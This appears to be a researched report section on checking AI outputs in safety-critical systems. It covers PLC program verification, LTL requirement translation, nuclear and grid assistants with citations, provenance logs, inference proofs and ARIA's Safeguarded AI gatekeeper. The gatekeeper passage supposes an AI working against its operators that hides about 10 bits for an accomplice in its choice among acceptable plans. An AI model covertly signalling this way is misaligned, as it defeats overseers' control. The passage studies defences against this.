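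A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. One program in the second study was meant to shift four bits along by one place and bring in a 0, turning 1111 into 0111. GPT-4o's version updated the bits in the wrong order, so the 0 overwrote all four. A later reset hid the mistake, and the final outputs were correct. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly.

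The 72.6% pass rate could overstate or understate the share of correct programs. A program with five properties passes if the model checker proves four of them, and the fifth might be the one that prevents an accident. Some failures may also be correct programs that the model checker couldn't handle, because Tu and colleagues count an inconclusive result as a failure. In a separate set of programs from the same system, the model checker reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. This is a serious gap because timers are common in industrial control.

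Engineers who reviewed the 117 tasks also found defects in the formal specifications of 43. Some had wrong constants or contradicted themselves. Others were tautologies, which are true of every program, so even a dangerous controller would have satisfied them. The researchers revised 53 tasks before running the comparison.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also rebuilt the SemaPLC system to test how reliable its own acceptance gate was. The gate relies largely on tests that the language model derives from the written requirement. It accepted 75 programs, six of which (8%) failed the scan-by-scan comparison, and rejected 42 that passed. Such a gate may be useful to a programmer, but it doesn't meet the condition that the checker must be sound.

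### Turning a requirement into a formula

A sound checker enforces the formal requirement, even if it differs from what the engineer meant. Suppose a requirement reads, "Once started, the pump runs unless the operator presses stop." The engineer means that the pump runs until someone presses the button. If a translator treats "unless" as "if not", the formula requires the pump to run whenever nobody is pressing the button, so the pump would have to restart as soon as the operator let go. Even a perfect checker would then reject the correct controller, which keeps the pump off, and accept a dangerous one that restarts it.

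Language models make this mistake. Requirements like this are often written in linear temporal logic, which adds "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examines 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and describes GPT-4o misreading "unless" in this way in a navigation rule. In another requirement, GPT-4o did not account for the time the system may take to produce its output. The correct formula requires the right output to appear eventually. That formula would still accept a system that took an hour, so an engineer who needs an answer within a second has to specify that limit.

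*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a rough error rate. With a few worked examples in the prompt, language models translated 11 of 15 requirements perfectly or nearly so. On one of the other four, they consistently misused "if … then" and produced a formula that contradicted the requirement. On another, they did not properly represent who was supposed to do what. The study recommends that people check complex requirements of these two kinds. Many safety rules contain conditions, so people could have to check a large share of them.

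Researchers have tried several remedies. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* breaks each requirement into smaller units of meaning before translating it. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning. With NASA's FRET tool, which Tan mentions, engineers write their requirements in structured English that the tool can translate, rather than in free text.

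Software can also check the formula itself for contradictions and tautologies without knowing what the engineer wanted, and it can compare a limit with the table it came from. But if the engineer meant 80 degrees and typed 90, nothing in the formula will look wrong. To catch such errors, Tan suggests tracing every clause back to the requirement, trying the specification on test cases, and having a second person derive it independently. These steps make errors less likely, but they can't prove that an informal requirement and a formula mean the same thing.

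Tan also works out when a gated AI does better than the existing way of working. Let A be the share of AI designs that the gate admits. Let q be the share of those same cases in which the existing process would have made an error, and γ the share of admitted designs that satisfy the formal text but not the real requirement. If the checker is sound, and rejected cases turn out as well as they would have without AI, the share of correct designs changes by

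A × (q − γ).

Suppose the gate admits 80% of designs, and human designers would have got 5% of those wrong. If the specification misses a fault in 2% of the admitted designs, the new process raises the share of correct designs by 2.4 percentage points. If it misses a fault in 8%, the share falls by 2.4 points, even though the checker applies the specification without error.

The difficulty is measuring γ, which makes sense only for recurring work, not for a single wing spar. Engineers could fully review a random sample of admitted designs. By the rule used for runway images, finding no faults in about 300 designs would show with 95% confidence that γ is below 1%, but only if the reviewers noticed every fault that the specification had missed.

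## Assistants for nuclear plants and grid control rooms: tracing an answer to its source

A gate needs a formal specification to test a design against. There is usually no such specification when a plant engineer asks a language model which procedure applies to a leaking valve, so the engineer's main protection is being able to see where the answer came from. Many US nuclear plants now have assistants that search documents, and researchers have built others that run power-grid studies on request.

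"Traceable" can refer to several features of such an assistant. Its answer may cite a document or link a number to the solver run that produced it. Other software may estimate which inputs most affected a neural network's output. A tamper-evident record may show which model ran on which data, and when. These features give evidence about different steps, and any of them can lead back to a source that is wrong.

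### What the assistants may do

In 2024, PG&E, the utility that runs the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The tool, Neutron Enterprise from the start-up Atomic Canyon, finds documents and writes short summaries of them. *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (The Markup, 2025) reports that it runs on eight Nvidia processors without cloud access, so that sensitive documents don't leave the site. At first it covered only public regulatory documents, and PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later. PG&E estimates that its staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for such information.

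PG&E calls Neutron a "copilot" but not a "decision-maker". Staff have used it regularly since August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). A consultant to the safety committee reported that people at the plant still make the decisions and confirm that Neutron's output is correct. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that AI should not be running a nuclear plant "right now".

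In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched a related assistant called NIVA for the whole US fleet. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one part answers questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and another finds past events that resemble the user's problem. Three industry organisations helped develop and validate NIVA, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). An IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reports that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI in 2026 and most have done so. It also says that NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn report to people and are kept well away from plant operations.

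That boundary may move. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and planned to pilot it by the end of 2026. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a program that diagnoses plant faults with generative AI that explains them to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. In a talk covered by 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, a US Department of Energy scientist set out a much larger role for AI in nuclear power.

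The grid assistants are research prototypes. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes one that takes a typed question, works out which calculations it needs, runs them in a conventional solver and explains the results. It can solve optimal power flow and simulate the loss of each line in turn. The researchers tested it on public grids with 14 to 300 buses. A separate project, *Grid-Mind* (2026), studies how a new connection would affect a grid. Both produce studies for people to read and do not send commands to equipment.

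### What the nuclear regulators have said

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It contains neither requirements nor official guidance. The regulators classify uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. If a failure could significantly affect safety but people can check the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust checking process, because an unnoticed error could still do harm. If there is no time for a check, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the consequences.

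An assistant can affect safety even if it has no connection to the reactor controls. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which causes more reactor shutdowns and puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. A document assistant that overlooked a maintenance requirement could have the same effect.

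No standard specifically covers AI systems that help reactor operators make decisions in the control room. The three regulators consider it reasonable to expect the company to identify the closest existing standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, and work out where they don't fit. The company would then have to deal with the remaining risks, possibly by adding conventional systems.

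The regulators also worry that staff will trust an AI system too little or too much. Reactor operators can memorise a plant's logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions, but they can't do this with a neural network. If they assume the AI is always right, "human verification is effectively bypassed". The paper states that there is no method to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that nobody can yet transparently interpret how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. It suggests getting the necessary reliability from the rest of the system, for example by having conventional software limit what the AI can output.

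Since then, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. In October 2024 it found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification, according to an NRC web page last reviewed in November 2026. (The page now calls AI "super intelligence".) The finding may sound more reassuring than it should, because an NRC-sponsored report from the same month found fewer than 100 regulatory gaps but no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could help fill them, according to The Markup.

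The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a framework for using language processing in nuclear oversight, for instance to classify reports of events at plants. Experts would still make the judgements. An NRC official has said that AI is already shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Regulators may therefore have to trace AI answers in their own work as well as in the plants they oversee.

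### From an answer to a document

Suppose an operator asks an assistant for the emergency rating of transformer T4. This is the load that T4 may carry for a limited time, here four hours, after other equipment has failed. The screen shows 480 MVA (megavolt-amperes, the unit for a transformer's load) and a link to page 12 of the ratings book.

Most assistants of this kind produce such an answer by retrieval-augmented generation. Software first splits every document into short passages. A neural network then converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The network converts each question the same way, and a search program finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The language model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer that refers to them. NIVA's search uses models that Atomic Canyon trained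 on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. iGrow News (2026) reports that NIVA's answers include inline citations.

The citation lets the operator open page 12 and read the rating. A wrong summary doesn't alter the document, as The Markup points out. But the citation doesn't show that the page supports the answer, and in other fields cited sources often don't. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested language models on medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

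Restricting the search to professional documents reduces errors but still leaves too many. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools, which search a specialised collection, as the nuclear assistants do. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Newer models probably do better. Neither PG&E nor Atomic Canyon appears to have published comparable figures for Neutron or NIVA, so an outsider can't tell how often the assistants' citations support their answers.

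A citation can also support the answer even if the language model did not use the cited passage to produce it. The model may generate the figure 480 MVA from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and reports that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not relied on the cited document.

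Engineers can test whether an assistant uses the page it cites by altering a copy of that page. If they change a rating from 480 to 430 in a test copy of page 12 and the assistant still answers 480, it isn't using the page. An operator who finds 480 on the genuine page has good support for the answer either way. But when the rating changes, an assistant that relies on its memory may keep giving the old value and cite the new page for it.

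### From a number to a solver run

The operator then asks how much load T4 would carry if the transformer next to it failed. No document contains the answer, because it depends on the present state of the grid. An assistant like GridMind would run a power-flow calculation with the neighbouring transformer removed and report, say, 460 MVA, or 96% of the emergency rating.

Jin and colleagues designed GridMind so that every number it reports matches a field in a stored solver result. Before using a result, the system checks that the solver has converged and that supply and demand balance to within 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MVA with the usual base. It stores the solver's settings, the software versions and the time. It also keeps a list of every change to the grid model during the session, and labels each stored outage result with a code derived from that list. This should stop it from reusing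 a result that was calculated before someone changed the loads.

An investigator can therefore rerun the calculation and see whether it gives 460. This is stronger evidence than a citation, because the investigator compares two numbers instead of judging what a passage means. But it depends on the language model copying the number correctly. GridMind's prompt instructs the model never to fabricate solver outputs, but an instruction can't guarantee that it won't. *Grid-Mind* adds two safeguards: software that forces the model to call a solver for certain questions, and a check of the finished answer against the solver's results. It still failed 7 of the 56 scenarios in its own regression tests. A safer design would have ordinary software insert the stored number into the text, so that the model never writes it.

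The link also covers only the numbers. If an operator asks GridMind which line is most critical, the solver calculates the overloads and voltages after each outage, but the language model weighs these results and ranks the lines. In one example from the 118-bus grid, the solver calculates that losing a certain line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one bus to 0.928 per unit. The claim that this outage is worse than another, which overloads one line by more, would be the language model's judgement.

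GridMind completed its optimal power flow task on the 118-bus grid with all six language models tested, so current models can operate a solver on a well-known public test case. This task doesn't measure how reliably they would choose the right study for an unusual question about a real grid.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Some warnings come from a neural network that processes sensor readings directly, so there is no document or solver run to cite as the source. Input attribution tries to estimate how much each input contributed to the output. For an image, the result is usually a map highlighting the pixels that seem to have mattered most.

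The difficulty is that "contributed" has more than one meaning. Suppose a network outputs 1, a warning, if either of two temperature sensors in T4 reads high, and 0 otherwise. Both read high, so it warns. One method removes each input in turn and measures the change in the output. Removing either sensor changes nothing, because the other still triggers the warning, so both sensors get a score of 0. The Shapley method, on which the popular tool SHAP is based, adds the inputs one at a time and averages each one's effect over every possible order. The sensor that comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the scores are

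(1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 for each sensor.

Both methods worked correctly, but an investigator who saw only the first result might conclude that the temperature sensors had nothing to do with the warning.

Attribution maps can also fail to reflect the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. Some popular kinds of map hardly changed. They mostly traced edges in the image, so they would have looked just as convincing for a network that had learned nothing.

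A language model's attention weights determine how much each word draws on the others, which makes them a built-in candidate for attribution. But work by Jain and Wallace, cited in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026), shows that these weights often fail to reflect causal relationships. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that for most neural networks, a class of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the network would behave if an input changed.

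Attribution may still help engineers find faults during development. If an attribution map suggests that a runway detector relies on a patch of sky, they can alter the sky and check whether the detector's output changes. The evidence then comes from this experiment rather than from the map.

### A record that reveals tampering

A provenance record describes how an answer was produced. The usual standard, W3C PROV, distinguishes entities (such as documents and answers), activities (such as a model run) and agents (people or software). For T4, the record would show that a run at 14:02 used the operator's question and page 12 of revision 7 of the ratings book, and generated the answer "480 MVA". It would also identify the person who accepted the answer.

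Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes that such a record should contain, for every passage an AI writes, the model version, the prompt version, the documents retrieved and any changes a person made. In this design, a conventional program rejects any claim that has neither a link to approved evidence nor a label marking it as an assumption for a person to review. This guarantees that the link exists but, as Moghaddam acknowledges, not that the evidence supports the claim. The paper illustrates the design with worked examples but doesn't measure how it performs.

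Software can make later changes to a record detectable by computing its hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Changing 480 to 430 in a record would produce a different hash. If each record also includes the hash of the previous one, altering an old record breaks the chain of matching hashes from that point on.

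Someone who controls the entire log could still recompute all the later hashes. The plant can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as its regulator. The outside party doesn't need to see the records, and its copy of the hash also shows that they existed when the hash was sent. This doesn't help if a record was false when the software wrote it.

Records can also have gaps. Temel tested a detailed logging system on a simulated warehouse robot that made ten decisions a second. For each decision, the log was meant to contain the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. When the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 m away, for example, the log also noted that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 m away. Temel reports that investigators could fully reconstruct 98.1% of 500 decisions, but also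 that they could not fully reconstruct 23 of them, which implies 95.4%. The lower figure is more plausible, because the simulation was set to cut off the reason in 2% of cases and, in another 2.5%, to run out of time before working out what would have changed the decision. Either way, the result mostly reflects the failure rates that Temel chose.

Storing decision logs can be a problem for robots. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision. For 100,000 robots, that would exceed 30 petabytes in six months, the period for which European rules require operators to keep such logs. A control-room assistant that answers a few hundred questions a day would need very little space, so there is no good reason to keep only summaries.

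### Proving which model produced an answer

A log entry that names a model is only a statement by whoever runs the computer. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier could substitute a cheaper one and log the name of the better one. A cryptographic proof of inference can rule this out, even if the supplier keeps the model secret.

The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Software then rewrites the model's calculations as equations in whole numbers. When the model answers a question, the supplier produces a proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, the question and the answer. The customer can check the proof much faster than they could run the model.

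A simple example shows how checking can take less work than computing. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a supplier claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication again would take 4,096³, or about 69 billion, individual multiplications. Instead, the customer picks a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and checks whether

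A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes only about 50 million multiplications. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate random checks of this kind, which also hide the weights.

Producing the proof is still slow. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reports about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 40-token answer would take 100 minutes. An operator responding to low voltage could not wait that long, though an investigator could request a proof afterwards. The equations also use rounded whole numbers in place of the model's usual arithmetic, so the supplier must run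 that rounded version for the proof to apply to the answer on the screen.

A proof adds less for a system like Neutron, which runs on the plant's own processors, because the plant can store the model and rerun it on the recorded question and passages. The record then has to include any random numbers the model used to choose its words. Even then, rounding can differ if the computer processes other questions in the same batch, as with the corrected grid dispatches, and a tiny difference may change a word.

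### Where the rating can go wrong

The answer about T4 passes through several steps between the ratings book and the operator's decision, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | Possible fault | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | The assistant still has revision 7, although revision 8 is in force | Compare the revision in the record with the plant's list of current documents |
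| Scanning | The software reads a printed 430 as 480 | Look at the image of the page, not the extracted text |
| Search | The passage is about transformer T14 | Open the citation |
| Language model | It takes the 15-minute rating instead of the four-hour one | Read the column headings on the cited page |
| Solver | Its database contains an old rating | Compare the database with the current ratings book |
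| Screen | The time limit of four hours is missing | Compare the screen with the cited page |

An operator who opens the cited page would catch several of these faults, if the link leads to the original and not to the text the software extracted from it. The out-of-date revision is harder to notice, because 480 does appear on page 12 of revision 7. Software could easily check the revision number before showing the answer, which would be more dependable than expecting an operator to remember to check during an emergency.

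Suppose none of these faults has occurred. The assistant cites the current revision, the model has copied the number correctly, the log is intact and a cryptographic proof confirms which model ran. But one of T4's cooling pumps failed last week, so the transformer can now safely carry only 450 MVA, and nobody has updated the ratings book. If the neighbouring transformer fails, the predicted load of 460 MVA will be 102% of what T4 can carry, while the screen shows 96%.

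To check the answer, the operator needs information that reached the control room by another route, such as an alarm on the cooling pump or a thermometer in the transformer's oil. Checking it against the solver would not help, because the solver's rating comes from the same book.

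## The Safeguarded AI programme: recommendations that carry a proof

An operator who can trace an answer to its source must still judge whether it is safe to act on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should have to deliver evidence of safety with their outputs, and that a separate program should check this evidence before anyone acts on them. The paper calls this guaranteed safe AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is putting £59 million into a programme to develop the idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally planned to try it on physical systems such as power grids, but has decided to start with cybersecurity.

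### The gatekeeper

The proposal combines a system model, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a world model, with a specification and a verifier. The verifier must produce auditable evidence that, according to the model, an output meets the specification. ARIA calls this a gatekeeper, because the AI cannot affect the world directly and only outputs with a guarantee get through.

The water tank's runtime check was a very simple gatekeeper. The new proposal is to put a gatekeeper around AI systems that are far too large to verify and may even be working against their operators. Such a system could still do some harm through its choice among acceptable plans. If 1,000 dispatches all meet the specification, choosing one can send about 10 bits of hidden information to an accomplice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests also requiring a proof that the solution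 is unique, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. For a grid, the specification might have to require the single cheapest dispatch, and proving that a dispatch is the cheapest is much harder than proving that it is feasible.

The guarantee does not have to be absolute. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

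P(harm if operators follow the recommendation) ≤ P(harm if they do nothing) + δ,

where δ is the largest extra risk that the specification allows.

Suppose a storm is coming and the tank has a 3% chance of overflowing if nobody acts. The AI recommends opening a drain, which would reduce the chance to 1%. A fixed limit of 0.5% would reject this recommendation and leave the chance of overflow at 3%. The relative specification accepts it, even with δ = 0. But it would also accept a plan with a 2.9% chance of overflow, even though a much safer one exists.

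Someone also has to define "doing nothing". For the tank, it could mean closing the valve, keeping last hour's inflow, or doing what the operators would have done without the AI. For a moving car, letting go of the wheel would be a dangerous baseline. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot just switch off its controller when something looks wrong, so it needs a trustworthy backup to bring it to a safe state. In their driving example, the full specification applies in stated scenarios, and in all others the backup has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules.

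They also grade each part by how much safety it could provide. A system model is at Level 1 if it is a trained black-box simulator, Level 3 if experts have fully audited it, and Level 4 if someone has proved it consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers have a separate scale, on which a standard set of tests is at Level 2 and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at Level 9. Strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, but a good verifier cannot make up for a poor model. The TaxiNet proof would score highly for its verifier, but its system model included a learned image generator, which is roughly Level 1.

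### Why certificates are hard to find and easy to check

The AI can find the proof and deliver it as a certificate, because the gatekeeper would be slow if it had to find every proof itself. Finding a proof can mean searching a huge number of possibilities, while checking one takes little work, as with the operating-theatre schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a safety proof. People have to trust that code, but they don't have to understand the AI or its proof.

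For a physical system that changes over time, a common kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls whenever the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

Suppose the AI adjusts the tank's inflow continuously to keep the level at 8 m. Let x be the deviation from 8 m in metres, and suppose the system model gives its rate of change per hour as

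dx/dt = −x + x³.

At 8.5 m, for example, x is 0.5 and the level falls at 0.375 m an hour. As a Lyapunov function, try V = x². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0. From any level between 7 and 9 m, the deviation therefore keeps shrinking, so the level returns towards 8 m and never reaches the 10 m limit. This is a closed-loop guarantee for unlimited time, and nobody had to calculate the path from each starting level. But it doesn't cover levels above 9 m. At 9.2 m, the same controller makes the level rise at about 0.53 m an hour until the tank overflows.

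For a system with one variable, x² is an obvious guess, but the obvious guess often fails when there are several variables. A pendulum, for example, swings past its resting point many times before it stops, so its squared distance from that point keeps rising and falling. Its energy is a better choice because friction reduces it. Nobody has a general method for finding such a function for a power grid controlled by a neural network.

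A neural certificate is a neural network trained to serve as a Lyapunov function or a similar function. Training penalises the network wherever its value fails to fall. A verifier then searches for states where the value still doesn't fall, and these counterexamples are added to the next round of training. Ammann's thesis presents this as a way to get certificates for systems where writing one by hand would be infeasible.

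The verifier still has to check every state in the region, which is a neural network verification problem. The tools in the 2025 verification competition could solve such problems for control systems, but only for networks with at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters. Checking a neural certificate is easier than finding one, but these limits suggest it could still be infeasible for a national grid.

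Other certificates bound a probability, as the do-nothing specification requires. Suppose the tank's level rises by 0.1 m in an hour with probability 1/4 and falls by 0.1 m with probability 3/4. Let n be the number of 0.1 m steps left below the 10 m limit, and let W = (1/3)ⁿ. A rise triples W and a fall divides it by three, so its average value an hour later is

1/4 × 3W + 3/4 × W/3 = W.

W is 1 at the limit and doesn't grow on average, so the chance of reaching the limit before the level falls back to 8 m is at most W's starting value. At 9.5 m, n is 5 and the chance is at most 1/243, or about 0.4%. Mathematicians call a quantity that never grows on average a supermartingale. ARIA funds a project at the University of Birmingham on certificates of this kind.

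### The original plan and its first projects

The programme began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

The work had three parts. In the first, theorists would develop languages for writing system models, specifications and certificates, and others would build software for these languages. For the second, ARIA's (2025) call for applications offered a single organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. In the third, other teams would apply the results to real problems. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects and gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible applications.

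One of the first application projects was SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, which deals with electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Millions of these devices could help balance the British grid, but there are too many for a central computer to control each one. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes using many AI controllers that learn to coordinate by trial and error. Grid operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. The project therefore set out to create test problems and a software platform, and then extend the platform to work with a gatekeeper.

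SAGEflex's two main results in 2026 were GradMAP, a method for coordinating large numbers of devices while taking account of network limits and uncertainty, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by quickly adjusting their processors' power limits. PSAL Oxford's summary of these results mentions neither a gatekeeper nor a certificate. A method can take account of network limits without guaranteeing that they are met, as the penalty-trained networks for grid dispatch showed.

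A second project, SAILS, works on the supply of medicines. Its team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. University of Oxford (2025) announced a third project, which aimed to use an existing verification program, PRISM, to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes.

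All three projects started with the slow work of describing a system and building models and test cases. That may be the right place to start, but none appears to have reported a case in which an AI recommendation for a working physical system came with a checked certificate.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had stopped the £18 million machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the new organisation was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

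ARIA moved the £18 million to the software tools, which it will publish as open source. If AI companies train their models with these tools, the models should get better at writing proofs, which would make the tools more useful. Dalrymple also argued that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

ARIA then cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems but let the existing projects finish. ARIA says the original plan depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which has turned out to be false. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to letting people use powerful AI through a general chat service. If anyone can use such AI, a gatekeeper in a control room can protect the grid from its own AI assistant but not from an attacker's AI.

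Ammann, who had become programme director, set out the new plan in the thesis of May 2026, concluding that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time and that the programme should concentrate on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first because AI is making attacks easier. Dalrymple had also favoured cybersecurity because results come faster in information technology and because many connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control now run over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He suggested a formally verified firewall for such connections as a first demonstration.

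There was also a precedent in HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs grew too fast with the size of the software. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can overcome this problem.

The programme still aims to provide certified decision support for physical systems, but at a later stage. Ammann's thesis gives the example of "a planning tool whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". Possible uses include grid dispatch, railway signalling, airspace management and medicine supply. The thesis gives no date and leaves open whether ARIA will invite more applications in 2027. Ammann expects the most important uses to come from other organisations after the programme ends,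 so a grid operator who wants a certified dispatch tool will probably have to get it from outside the programme.

### Whether a model can capture the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

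Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a gatekeeper could check whether a DNA sequence is dangerous before a machine produces it. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection to an earlier proposal. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world.

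Ammann answers that the model has to be sound but not precise. It may give a range instead of a single value, as long as the range always contains the true value. To rule out infection by a virus, for instance, it might be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't need a simulation of the body. For people's behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring a plan to be safe for every action in a set of things people might do.

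In the earlier tank example, a downpour that the model had left out made the tank overflow. Suppose the model now allows for anything from 0 to 100 litres of rain an hour. At a level of 8 m, the largest recommendation that the gatekeeper accepts falls only slightly, from 2 to 1.9 cubic metres. But if the engineers are so unsure about the rain that they allow for up to 2 cubic metres an hour, the gatekeeper rejects every positive inflow, and the model is sound but useless. Commenting on Ammann's replies, a critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted calls it "risible" to claim that ranges can be both sound and narrow enough to be useful.

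That seems too strong for grids and water tanks, because engineers know their physics well, but about right for new viruses. Ammann accepts much of this. The replies describe the approach as a poor fit for chatbots and best suited to fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

The model needs current data as well as correct physics. Transformer T4's rating was out of date, although the laws governing it were never in doubt. Ammann proposes a runtime monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup if they differ. The monitor tests whether the model is right, which the guarantee depends on. This answers the same critic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

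Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee over time. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With hourly steps and ε = 0.1%, this is 97.6% for a day but about 0.02% for a year. The paper therefore suggests guarantees for short periods, after which the system has to pass verification again or shut down safely. Repeating the same proof every day wouldn't help unless someone also checked the model against new data. Ammann adds that a gatekeeper can check just a few steps ahead if it ensures that a backup controller could still recover, much as the cruise-control envelope always leaves room to brake.

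Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, since the machine could have a defect or a hidden modification. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but agrees that this requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

Dickson says most advocates of the approach expect proofs that can effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, replies that the 2024 paper does not depend on this, because a specification can allow some probability of harm. The paper supports that reply, but a probability calculated from the model is no more reliable than the model, so Dickson's main objection still applies.

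### Whether a specification can cover every harm

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is hard to define. People disagree about borderline cases, and a measurable substitute for harm can stop matching it once an AI system optimises for the substitute. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, which can consist of a genuine photograph shown out of context.

Ammann replies that a gatekeeper needs a list of states that a particular system must not enter, such as a tank level above 10 m or a line current above its rating, rather than a general definition of harm. Engineers can specify separately how well the system should perform. Other approaches to AI safety also have to specify what the AI should do, often less explicitly. A written specification at least lets regulators and the public see what it leaves out.

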